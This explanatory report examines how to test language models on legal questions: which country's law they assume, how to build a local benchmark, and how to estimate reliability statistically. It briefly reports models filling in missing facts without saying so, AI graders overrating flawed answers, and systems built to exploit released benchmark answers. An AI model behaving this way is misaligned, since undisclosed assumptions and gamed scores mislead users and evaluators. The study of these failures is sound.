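A simple check would be to give the models the same facts and the same pool of conclusions, but ask about one jurisdiction at a time. If GPT-5.6's accuracy rose to nearly 100%, the format would explain its errors. Until someone runs this check, 43.7% and 40.5% should not be quoted as measures of how well these models distinguish between legal systems. The single-jurisdiction task is also closer to what most users ask, although a company comparing dismissal rules in three countries might well ask about all of them at once.

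### Which country's law does a model assume?

CrossLex always names the jurisdiction, but people asking for help often do not. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* tested what models do in that case, using 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. The seven models included GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses by the country whose rules they mainly described, and a second annotator agreed on 83% of a sample.

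The table averages the seven models. In the "one answer" condition, the instructions told the model to give only its single best response.

| Language and instruction | US | China | Another country | Several countries or none in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 24% | 4% | 1% | 72% |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1% | 51% | 0% | 48% |
| English, one answer | 75% | 1% | 16% | 9% |
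| Chinese, one answer | 2% | 53% | 1% | 43% |

All seven models, American and Chinese, favoured China more when prompted in Chinese and the United States more when prompted in English. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese may therefore get Chinese rules instead of German ones. The instruction to give one answer also had a large effect in English, so configuring a legal chatbot to be brief and decisive may carry a similar risk. However, the prompts were bare topics, whereas a message from someone with a real problem might contain clues to the jurisdiction, such as a currency or the name of a court.

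A broader test found more American influence outside English. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, including some about law, in 12 languages. Across the 11 languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies, although it matched only 26% of the local answers. (A reply of "21" to a question in Indonesian about the drinking age is correct, because Indonesia and the United States have the same limit.)

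Mor-Lan and colleagues counted a reply if it mentioned the US answer at all. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the US answer alongside a correct local one, and in 6.5% it gave the US answer instead of the local one. The study of Chinese and English prompts counted only the main country in each response, which may explain why it found so few American answers in Chinese.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that, among countries that share a language, models favoured the larger ones. Replies in English gave too much weight to the United States and too little to Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, while replies in French favoured France over Haiti and Mali. Australian users may therefore get answers based on American law if they don't name their country and, as Allens found, on English or European law even if they do.

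The default seems to appear less often in ordinary use. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on real English queries. When a query gave no sign of a place, about 9% of answers assumed an American setting if the models had no web search, and 13% did if they had it. The rate for legal questions could be much higher, because only a small share of the queries concerned law and many of the others, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere.

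In an older British test, staff at The Open University asked ChatGPT (with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), Bing and Bard six questions typical of a free legal clinic, covering family, employment, consumer and housing law. According to their article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the first answers often relied on American law, frequently without making this clear. The test was small and developers have since replaced these chatbots, so it cannot give a current rate, but it shows that the problem can arise in everyday legal questions.

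### Does naming the place, or asking for it, help?

Naming the jurisdiction in a question should remove the model's need to guess, and the high single-jurisdiction scores in CrossLex suggest that leading models do use that information. But a search found no study that compared a model's answers to the same legal questions with and without the jurisdiction named and checked them against local law, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

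Naming the place in the prompt also does not fully solve the problem, since a model may still lack accurate information about the local law. Every prompt in Feng's *Place Matters* named the city, yet the rate of false legal information from models of late 2024 varied significantly between Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

Published exam scores usually come from tests that specify the jurisdiction. The prompt for the Swiss exams used by Fan and colleagues instructs the model to assume Swiss law unless the question says otherwise, and *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, does the same for German law. A good score on either test doesn't show which country's law the model would apply for a user in Zurich or Berlin who didn't mention the country.

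A model can instead ask where the user is. When a tenant writes "My landlord will not repair the heat" and asks about the deadline for a claim, Taranukhin and Shwartz count both a universal 30-day deadline and a flat refusal as failures. A good reply explains the usual steps for requesting repairs and asks for the location and the date of notice before stating a deadline. In *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that makes the user select a location before it answers. This is easy to build, but their description of the system includes no evidence that it reduces wrong-jurisdiction errors.

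Models do not reliably ask for missing information without being told to. *LexPilot* (2026) gave three models requests for advice on Chinese civil disputes that lacked essential details. The models pointed out the gap in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases, and predicted a verdict anyway in 34.4% to 41.3%. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites an earlier experiment in which models filled in missing information without saying so 41.1% of the time. Neither result concerns a missing jurisdiction, and models may handle that gap better, since most replies to the English topic prompts above did not commit to one country. But a general answer still leaves the user to work out which rules apply.

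Even the user's correct location may not settle which law governs. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) stresses that the question of which court can hear a case is separate from the question of which country's law that court must apply. In one case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a federal court in South Dakota had to apply Nebraska law to an accident claim, mainly because both parties lived in Nebraska. The GPT model in that experiment followed the rules on choosing between states' laws in every instance, so a model can work out the governing law if it has the relevant facts. For an accident claim, a chatbot would need to know where the accident happened, where each party lives and which court has the case, as well as where the user is.

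## Building a test for one jurisdiction

Published scores seldom cover the court, task and date that a user cares about, so an organisation may have to test a model before relying on it. For example, an advice centre in Lyon that is considering a model for tenants' questions would need a set of realistic questions, with answers that French housing lawyers accept. It would also need to check whether a high score reflects legal knowledge or a flaw in the test.

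Flaws in a test are easy to miss. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested nine models on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, but none from OpenAI or Google. After auditing the benchmark for a revised version, Ovcharov withdrew several earlier findings. The revision documents each error and its effect on the scores, so it is a good guide to what can go wrong in a smaller test.

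### Define the task and the user

A test measures performance only on the tasks it contains. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Paxton AI, which advertised more than 94% accuracy for a tool that classifies how later cases treat earlier ones. The test only required the tool to recognise when one case explicitly overruled another, which a simple word-counting program can do almost perfectly.

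Multi-Legal-Bench takes its correct answers from the data that court registries publish with each decision, such as the type of court, the form of the decision and the subject area. These labels are free and cover many thousands of cases. A test built on them is useful to a court that wants to sort its archive, but a high score is weak evidence that a model can tell a tenant how to recover a deposit.

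The Lyon centre could define its task in one sentence: a volunteer without legal training types a tenant's question in French and uses the reply to advise the tenant the same day. The test questions should therefore be in everyday French, and some should lack essential facts. The scoring should penalise a confident wrong answer more than a request for information, because no lawyer will catch the error.

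The centre should also test the product with the instructions and search settings the volunteers will use. According to Guha and colleagues, Google once used an unusual prompting method to put Gemini ahead of GPT-4 on a general knowledge test, but GPT-4 scored higher when evaluators tested both models under standard conditions.

### List the strata

A stratum is one part of a test, such as first-instance rent disputes, that the testers sample and score separately. The main ways to divide a legal test are by court level, area of law and date. The Lyon centre might need only first-instance matters but several housing topics, while an appeal lawyer might need several court levels but only one topic. If a statute has recently changed, questions from before and after the change belong in different strata.

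Serious cases should have their own stratum even if they are rare. Guha and colleagues cite a program that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays and scored 0.87 overall, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.77 on patients who had not yet been treated, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. In a legal test, the equivalent may be questions from tenants who have an eviction hearing next week. But each stratum needs enough questions to give a usable estimate, so a small test should have only a few strata.

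Models can be more accurate on decisions from higher courts or on those from lower courts. Ovcharov compared accuracy between court levels among decisions with the same correct label, so a different mix of labels could not explain the result. The table shows the average difference for the nine models.

| Task | Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Statistically significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
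| Dutch subject area | Appeal against first instance | −12.7 points | Yes |
| Dutch subject area | Highest courts against first instance | +1.4 points | No |
| Lithuanian case type | Appeal against first instance | +5.9 points | Yes |
| Lithuanian case type | Highest courts against first instance | +2.3 points | Yes |
| French subject area | Highest court against appeal | +9.1 points | No |
| French outcome from the facts | Appeal against highest court | −13.9 points | No |

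These results do not contradict Dahl and colleagues' finding for the US Supreme Court, because their test mainly measured recall, whereas here the models were given all or part of the text of each decision.

Because accuracy can vary with court level, a comparison between countries has to match the levels. In Multi-Legal-Bench's subject-area task, 89% of the French decisions come from appeal courts, while about 70% of the Dutch ones come from first-instance courts. A model might be right on 65% of first-instance decisions and 52% of appeal decisions in each of two countries. It would still score 61% in a country where 70% of the sample came from first instance and the rest from appeal, but 53% in one where 10% came from first instance. Testers could avoid this artificial gap by comparing each level separately or by using the same mix of levels for both countries.

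Courts of the same rank may do different work. France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not decide the facts again. Predicting its ruling from the facts is a different task from predicting who wins at first instance. A fair comparison would match courts by what they do as well as by rank.

### Sample from local sources

Published decisions are the easiest source, but they may not be representative of a court's work. Before France opened its case law to the public, it published only 0.3% of decisions from its civil and criminal courts, according to *La transformation numérique de la justice* (2025). Coverage is still uneven. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues collected first-instance civil decisions in July 2025. Only 86 of 164 courts had published any, and all the decisions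 dated from December 2023 or later. Dutch courts published about 5% of their decisions, according to *Investigating sentence severity with judicial open data* (2021), though they at least state their selection criteria.

An official register of verdicts can show how many are missing from a country's published judgments. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) compared Slovakia's published criminal judgments with a register of all 126,795 verdicts from 2018 to 2022, and matched about 89% of them. The share was above 90% for 40 of the 54 district courts but only 12% for one. Some of the gaps came from corrupt files and failed searches, but a test of that one court would still cover only a small and possibly unusual part of its work.

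The Lyon centre's own past enquiries are a better source because they show what tenants ask, how they ask it and which facts they leave out. The centre would have to remove personal details and check that its confidentiality rules allow this use. Lawyers can then write questions for strata in which real enquiries are rare. Questions written by lawyers tend to be tidier than real ones, so they should not make up the whole test. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, falls between the two, because legal experts wrote its questions from published judgments and law firm files.

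The testers should draw questions at random within each stratum instead of picking interesting ones. If they want to add difficult cases, they can score these separately, because a combined average would not accurately describe performance on either set. Bendová and colleagues did this when they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on finding the passage in a judgment that states the facts. The model's answer matched the annotators' exactly for 92% of an ordinary sample and 82% of a difficult one.

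### Have local lawyers write or check the answers

Some registry labels are unsuitable as answers in a test. In the French judgment-form task, 165 of the 787 decisions were labelled *autre* ("other"). Of these, 112 came from the Cour de cassation and were in substance ordinary judgments, and the models usually classified them that way. No model matched the registry on more than 2.4% of the 165, and these decisions account for about three fifths of the nine models' errors on the task. Excluding them raises the models' accuracy range from 54–78% to 69–98%. A French lawyer who read a few dozen of the labelled decisions would probably have noticed the problem.

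Lawyers can write the answers themselves or check drafts. Checking is faster, but people tend to accept answers they have already seen. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that second graders agree more with the first grade when they know it. As a reasonable compromise, two lawyers can answer at least part of the test independently, and a third can settle their disagreements.

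How often lawyers disagree depends on the question. Bendová and colleagues' law students agreed on 97% of the passages that state the facts. Floro and colleagues gave legal experts a harder task, deciding whether a French judgment applied an article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two experts agreed on only 67% of 1,015 deliberately difficult examples. The best automatic system wrongly answered "yes" mostly on the third of examples where the experts disagreed, and the other systems' errors followed the same pattern. Such an error may be a defensible legal opinion, so testers should report results on disputed questions separately. They could also accept more than one answer, or require the model to explain that the point is unsettled.

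Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend recording the jurisdiction, date and court to which each answer applies. They also argue that the categories for legal sources must fit the local system. For example, a form that classifies every precedent as either "controlling" or "persuasive" suits an American test better than a French one.

Lawyers' time is the main cost. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 expert hours for a first test of 250 questions. Detailed scoring criteria can make the test much more expensive. According to Nagl, each question in PLawBench took about three expert hours, which would be 750 hours for 250 questions. For *LexRubric* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, three experts worked on each question in turn and each received $44 to $74 per question. At those rates, 250 questions would cost about $33,000 to $55,000. A centre that cannot afford this should reduce the number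 of strata before it drops the second lawyer, because an error in the answer key distorts every model's score.

### Fix the scoring rules

The largest error in the earlier version of Multi-Legal-Bench came from missing accents. The scoring software compared the models' answers with a list of Czech labels typed without accents. If a model answered *usnesení*, the correct spelling for a type of procedural decision, the software marked it wrong because the list contained *usneseni*. This affected five of the seven models in that version and understated their accuracy by up to 90 percentage points. The reported scores had ranged from 0.3% to 75%, and the corrected ones range from 70% to 93%.

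The same mistake led to the false conclusion that Nemotron Super 3 was clearly better than the other models on this task. It also made three worked examples in the prompt seem to raise accuracy by 36 points on average, when they actually lowered it by about 2. Testers can catch such errors by reading some of the answers the software marks wrong, particularly when a capable model scores close to zero.

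The rules should also reflect how people will use the answers. Ovcharov's software read only the first line of each reply, which lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's scores because it often wrote several lines. Reading only the first line makes sense if another program will process the reply, but a tenant will read all of it.

Lawyers can grade answers to open questions with an overall mark or with a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should contain. Nagl describes a German mock exam that 15 or 16 people graded without a points scheme. On average, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale. In another German study, the spread was 5.3 points without a scheme and 2.9 with one.

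Lawyers can also compare two answers and choose the better one. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers judged model answers that the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. As Nagl reports, the lawyers' comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. Comparison is therefore a good way to choose between two products, but it cannot show whether either is good enough to use.

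A rubric for the Lyon centre should give credit for any defensible answer and penalise each mistake only once. The lawyers should decide in advance which errors make an answer fail outright, such as a wrong deadline for contesting an eviction. They should also count abstentions separately, whereas Dahl and colleagues counted them as correct answers.

### Use AI graders with care

A language model can apply a rubric far more cheaply than a lawyer, and it often grades better with a detailed local rubric. In a German study that Nagl reviews, GPT-5 graded student exams with and without the sample solution and points scheme. With both, its agreement with the human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. However, the public law result comes from only 16 scripts, and the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human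 graders.

Giving an AI grader a rubric did not make it reliable in an experiment with the exam for Poland's public procurement appeals board. According to Nagl, the grader had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which describes the experiment, concludes that models cannot reliably grade legal reasoning on their own. Han and colleagues likewise found only weak agreement between an AI grader and lawyers on real cases.

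Using several AI graders may not make marking more reliable. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that 26 models and three Thai bar examiners gave the same 15 essays. Some essays reached the right result without citing the provision that decides the case, and the official marking rules do not cover such answers. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Most models gave marks in or near the higher range, and none reproduced the strict examiner's marks. If a local court would reject an argument without that citation, a panel of AI graders could agree on a mark that is far too high.

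AI graders may also be less accurate on model-written answers, which are the ones a benchmark needs them to grade. In Nagl and colleagues' German test, the AI grader's marks for the correctness of the result had a correlation with human reviewers' marks of 0.76 for human-written answers but 0.62 for model-written ones. Before using an AI grader, the Lyon centre should have lawyers mark a sample of the tested model's answers without seeing the AI marks. It should then count how often the grader passes an answer that the lawyers fail, and repeat the check whenever the grading model changes.

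### Run simple baselines

Label leakage occurs when the text given to a model contains the correct answer. To look for it, Ovcharov wrote a short program that searches the first 1,500 characters of each decision for the name of a possible answer. If it finds none, it chooses the most common answer. The program contains no language model or legal knowledge.

The text of a decision can contain the answer without a model relying on it, so Ovcharov replaced the label names with a blank marker and tested the models again on the same decisions. The table gives the results for four tasks.

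| Task | Most common answer | Keyword search | Models, labels visible | Models, labels masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch judgment form | 50% | 96% | 99–100% | 52–100% |
| French court type | 33% | 84% | 99–100% | 92–100% |
| Polish judgment form | 33% | 66% | 67–74% | 57–71% |
| Lithuanian case type | 25% | 49% | 73–99% | 50–96% |

The Dutch task is to distinguish court rulings from advisory opinions by the Procurator General at the Supreme Court. When the labels were masked, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, hardly better than guessing, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The two models had seemed equally good before masking, so leakage can hide large differences between models as well as inflate their scores.

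In the French task, the keyword search did well, but masking lowered no model's score by more than 7 points, so the models had other ways to recognise the court. These need not involve legal knowledge. The masked Dutch decisions, for example, still named the office that issues the advisory opinions. A masked score is therefore only an upper limit on how much a task measures beyond looking up the label.

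Multiple-choice tests need a different check, which is to show a model the options without the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Ovcharov did this with 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian exam for prospective appeal court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right option 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. One question is about what a child under 14 may do alone. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". A model that knows the wording of the code can tell these apart without reading the question.

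Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku could usually answer from the options alone. Haiku's score on the remaining 8,128 fell to 20%, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49% without seeing the questions. Filtering a test with one model therefore does not stop a stronger one from guessing many of the answers. The format of the options matters more. Fan and colleagues' Swiss exams have options such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question, and models that saw only the options did no better than chance.

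The Lyon centre's questions are open-ended, so there are no multiple-choice options to give away the answer. To check its rubric, the centre could score a stock reply that would suit almost any country, such as advice to read the lease, write to the landlord and consult a lawyer. If that reply earns a third of the points, the rubric gives too much credit for general advice. Lawyers should also check that questions based on decided cases do not reveal the result, for example by calling a dismissal or eviction "unlawful".

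### Date the test and keep part of it private

Contamination means that a model has seen test material during training, so its score partly reflects memory. Remembering statutes is part of knowing the law, but a model that remembers the answer to a test question may be unable to handle a similar case.

Keeping the questions private prevents models from learning them directly, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that this does not help if the test is built on public documents. If a private question closely follows a published judgment, the model may remember who won. To avoid this, lawyers can change a fact so that the outcome is different, or write an entirely new case. The Thai examiners wrote their own questions and reference answers before anybody took the exam.

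Comparing older and newer decisions is another way to check whether models rely on memory of their training data. Ovcharov compared decisions from 2025 onwards with decisions up to 2023, and all nine models were slightly less accurate on the newer ones, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick could not have seen any decision from 2025 in training. If memory explained the decline, these two should have lost more than the others, but their losses of 2.4 and 2.1 points were within the others' range. This is evidence against a large effect of memory on these tasks, though it does not rule one out.

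If a test is already public, a model may have seen it. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) describes a quiz to check for this, in which models pick out a tax-law benchmark's original wording from several alternatives. A model that reliably picks the original has probably seen the benchmark.

Publishing part of a test lets outsiders judge its quality. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, released 30% of its cases and kept 70% private. Two systems built for the study to exploit the released answers did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. A similar gap in another system would be a warning sign that it, too, relies on the released answers. A small centre could publish its method and a few sample questions, and let an independent lawyer inspect the rest. It should also check the model provider's terms before the test, because every private question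 goes to the provider's servers.

Even a private test goes out of date. The centre should store the date of the law with each answer, have a lawyer recheck the affected answers after a reform, and run the test again when the provider changes the model.

### Who should build and pay for local tests

Testing a model's legal answers takes more work than testing in most fields because the right answer depends on place and time. Guha and colleagues point out that whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on where the patient lives, while eviction rules in the United States can differ by county. A thorough test of answers about eviction could require new questions for every county every year.

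They argue that no existing group has the money, skills and incentives to do this alone. Companies that sell legal AI have the money and technical skill but benefit from favourable results. After an academic study found hallucinations in 33% of a Thomson Reuters research tool's answers, the company responded by reporting an error rate of 10% from its own test. It did not explain how it built that test, so outsiders cannot tell why the figures differ.

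Law firms know how lawyers use these products, but may keep their results private for competitive advantage. Academics are more independent, but often lack money and access to commercial products. Journals also tend to require them to publish their data, which risks contamination, and offer little reward for repeating an old test on new models. Public bodies have the clearest duty to represent all users, but few have the technical staff needed.

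Guha and colleagues therefore recommend different arrangements for different budgets. With ample money, an independent institution could run the whole test every year on private data, much as the US standards agency NIST has periodically tested face recognition since 1994. With roughly a tenth of that budget, a public body could coordinate a consortium in which academics design the test and law firms contribute money and lawyers. With a tenth of that, they recommend grants for narrow tests of products used by people who cannot afford a lawyer, since these users are the least able to check the answers.

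They wrote their proposals for the United States, and doubt that even a federal agency could write good tests of state law. A small country or a single court is unlikely to have its own testing institution, but it can share software for scoring, keyword searches and masking with other countries, while local lawyers supply the questions and answers. The Lyon centre could also join with other French advice centres, because much of French tenancy law is national. Ten centres writing 25 questions each would produce a test of 250. A model's developer could help pay for it, as long as the centres chose the questions and published the result whatever it was.

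## Estimating reliability for a particular use

A local test gives a separate score for each stratum, but somebody deciding whether to use a model usually wants one figure for the whole service and an idea of how far off it could be. For example, a hypothetical legal-aid service tests a model on 100 questions at each of three court levels. The model answers 95% of the questions correctly for the highest court, 85% for appeals and 65% for first instance. According to the service's records, 5% of its clients' questions concern the highest court, 25% concern appeals and 70% concern first instance.

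### Weight the scores by use

The plain average of the three scores is 81.7%, which would be the right figure for a service that received equal numbers of questions about each court level. For any other service, each score needs a weight. If wₖ is the share of the service's questions that fall in stratum k, and aₖ is the model's accuracy there, then

expected accuracy = Σₖ wₖ · aₖ

For the legal-aid service, the weighted average is 0.05 × 95% + 0.25 × 85% + 0.70 × 65% = 71.5%. The model would get about 285 of every 1,000 questions from clients wrong, compared with 183 based on the plain average.

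*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates the same effect using a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. The first average would mislead someone who considers spans over 6 metres unsafe. Similarly, a legal-aid service that required 80% accuracy would accept this model on the plain average and reject it on the weighted one.

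Software engineers call the mix of demands on a system its operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and defines reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. This is a stricter measure than accuracy. If the legal-aid service's questions are independent of each other, the model has a 0.715⁵, or 19%, chance of answering five in a row correctly.

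The weights are also estimates. If 80% of the questions concerned first instance and only 15% concerned appeals, expected accuracy would be 69.5%. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cautions that no set of weights is uniquely correct. The service should therefore publish the score for each stratum next to the total, so others can apply their own weights.

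The formula also assumes that the model is as accurate on the real questions in each stratum as on the test questions. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption when reweighting scores for a new use. The assumption can fail if a stratum is too broad. Suppose that the 65% accuracy at first instance is an average of 80% on debt and 50% on family law, with equal numbers of test questions on each. If four in five of the service's first-instance clients have family problems and the rest have debt problems, accuracy at first instance is 56%, and the total falls from 71.5% to 65.2%.

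### Add a margin of error

Another 100 questions would have produced slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% interval for a score a from n independent questions:

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

At 65% accuracy, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 questions and 5 points with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

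For the weighted total, the margin is

1.96 × √(Σₖ wₖ² · aₖ(1 − aₖ)/nₖ)

With 100 questions per stratum, the service's estimate is 71.5% ± 6.8 points, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from first instance. Using 20 questions on the highest court, 60 on appeals and 220 on first instance would have cut the margin to about 5 points with the same total of 300, but 20 questions are too few for a precise estimate of reliability on the highest court by itself.

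The usual interval, whose formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is also unreliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions, the formula can give absurd results. If the model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the range is 85% to 105%, and if it gets all 20 right, the margin is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both available in free software. For 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%.

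A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a sizeable error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 50 questions is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 6%, so a model that gets one answer in 17 wrong still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. When a model makes no errors in n questions, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

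All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. If the service wrote five questions about each of 20 cases, a model that misunderstood one case might get all five wrong. In the worst case, the 100 questions would carry as much information as 20, and the margin at 65% accuracy would be 21 points instead of 9. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, which had 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

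Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't replace asking new questions, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck in which questions the testers chose. In the Australian test by Allens, for example, the 90 answers per model covered only 30 questions.

AI graders can make the estimate more precise if lawyers have marked some of the same answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating intervals directly from an AI grader's marks, because the grader may be consistently too generous. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the difference between two of the grader's averages:

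estimate = lawyers' average − β × (AI average on the answers lawyers marked − AI average on all answers)

Here β measures how closely the AI marks follow the lawyers' marks. Suppose lawyers pass 65 of 100 first-instance answers drawn at random from 1,000. The AI grader passes 80% of those 100 but 76% of the full 1,000, which suggests that the lawyers' sample was slightly easy. If β is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 65% − 0.6 × 4 points, or 62.6%. If the AI grader were too lenient everywhere, raising both AI averages by the same amount, the estimate would not change.

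On eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the method was as useful as having 2.7 to 11 times as many human-checked answers. The gain would probably be smaller in law, where AI graders have often agreed poorly with lawyers.

### When to report the worst stratum

In the example, the lowest score among the strata, or worst-group accuracy, is 65%. Worst-group accuracy can change greatly without a similar change in the average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) changed how they trained models for one language task and two image tasks. This raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, while average accuracy stayed high.

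The worst score is most useful when the service does not know its mix of questions or expects it to change. Whatever the mix of these three strata, expected accuracy cannot fall below the worst score of 65%, provided the scores are right. The worst score also matters when mistakes in one stratum do much more harm than in the others, because the weighted total treats a missed eviction deadline and a wrong court fee as equal errors. If the mix is stable and the errors are about equally serious, the weighted total is the better guide, because the worst score may lead a service to reject a model over a kind of question it almost never receives.

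With many small strata, though, the lowest score may be due to chance. If the service divides its first-instance test into ten topics with 30 questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 65% on all of them, the lowest topic score would still average about 52% and the highest about 78%. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of the gaps between groups exaggerate them for this reason.

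The service should therefore test the apparent worst topic again before drawing conclusions, using new questions because the old ones would repeat any bad luck in the first test. The results for the three court levels are clearer. With 100 questions each, the Wilson interval is 55% to 74% for first instance and 77% to 91% for appeals, so first instance is unlikely to have come last by chance.

### Compare two models on the same questions

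The service is also considering a second model, B, which gets 75 of the 100 first-instance questions right, compared with 65 for the original model, A. Treating these as two separate samples gives a difference of 10 ± 12.6 points, which could be due to chance.

But both models answered the same questions, and models tend to get the same questions wrong. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the two models on each question. Suppose both models are right on 63 questions and both are wrong on 23. Of the remaining 14, B alone is right on 12 and A alone on 2. The difference is now 10 ± 7.1 points. With so few disagreements, an exact test is safer than this formula. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

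Small tests can detect only large differences. Miller calculates that, under fairly favourable assumptions, a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. The same formula gives 87 questions for a difference of 10 points.

The better model at first instance may also be worse elsewhere:

| Model | Highest court | Appeal | First instance | Plain average | Service's mix |
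|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 65% | 81.7% | 71.5% |
| B | 95% | 75% | 75% | 81.7% | 76.0% |

The simple averages are identical, but B scores 4.5 points higher for this service. If the paired results on appeals are a mirror image of those at first instance, the margin of error on that difference is about 5.3 points. The service could reasonably choose B, but the results do not yet show that B is better for its clients overall.

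To make such comparisons, testers have to keep every model's result on every question, not only the totals. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can then calculate the intervals and run the tests.

### Borrow from similar courts with care

For one small first-instance court, the service has only ten questions, and model A got four right. The Wilson interval runs from 17% to 69%, which is too wide to be much use. If the service can't write more questions, it can borrow information from the other first-instance courts, where accuracy averages 65%.

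Statisticians call this partial pooling. It is a compromise between treating the court as unique and assuming that it is the same as the rest. In the version that Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested, the estimate is

B × (score predicted from similar groups) + (1 − B) × (the group's own score), where B = σ²/(σ² + V)

σ² is the sampling variance of the group's own score, and V is how much true accuracy varies between groups beyond what the prediction explains. For the small court, σ² is 0.4 × 0.6/10 = 0.024. If true accuracy typically differs between courts by about 8 points, V is 0.08² = 0.0064. B is then 0.79, and the estimate is 60%. If the court had scored 40% on 100 questions instead of ten, its own result would count for much more, and the estimate would be 47%.

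Fogliato and colleagues tried this with four small language models from 2023 and 2024, including Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, on a range of general tests. On average, squared error was about 30% lower than when they used each group's own score. They mention that test questions may be scarce for legal terms from specific jurisdictions, but they did not test the method on such terms.

In law, partial pooling can hide the failures that a local test is meant to find. If the small court applies a special rent control law and the model keeps giving the general rule, the score of 40% may be accurate. Pooling would then raise it to 60% because the model does well in courts where the general rule is correct. The formula is suitable only if, before seeing the results, the testers had no particular reason, such as a known difference in the law, to expect this court to differ from the others.

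Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly share information between related subjects, such as two programming languages, but not between distant ones, such as programming and law. Legal tests can sensibly group courts by the law they apply. Estimates for county courts that apply the same statute can share information about questions on that statute, even if local procedure needs its own stratum. Estimates for courts in neighbouring countries should not share information just because both countries have civil-law systems. Lawyers should choose the groups before anyone sees the scores, and should read the model's wrong answers for any court whose own score is far below its pooled estimate.

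### Plot errors against questions answered

The model has answered every question so far, but a service can also let it abstain when its confidence is low and pass those questions to a lawyer. Researchers call this selective prediction, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on weighing the harm of an error against the drawback of declining to answer.

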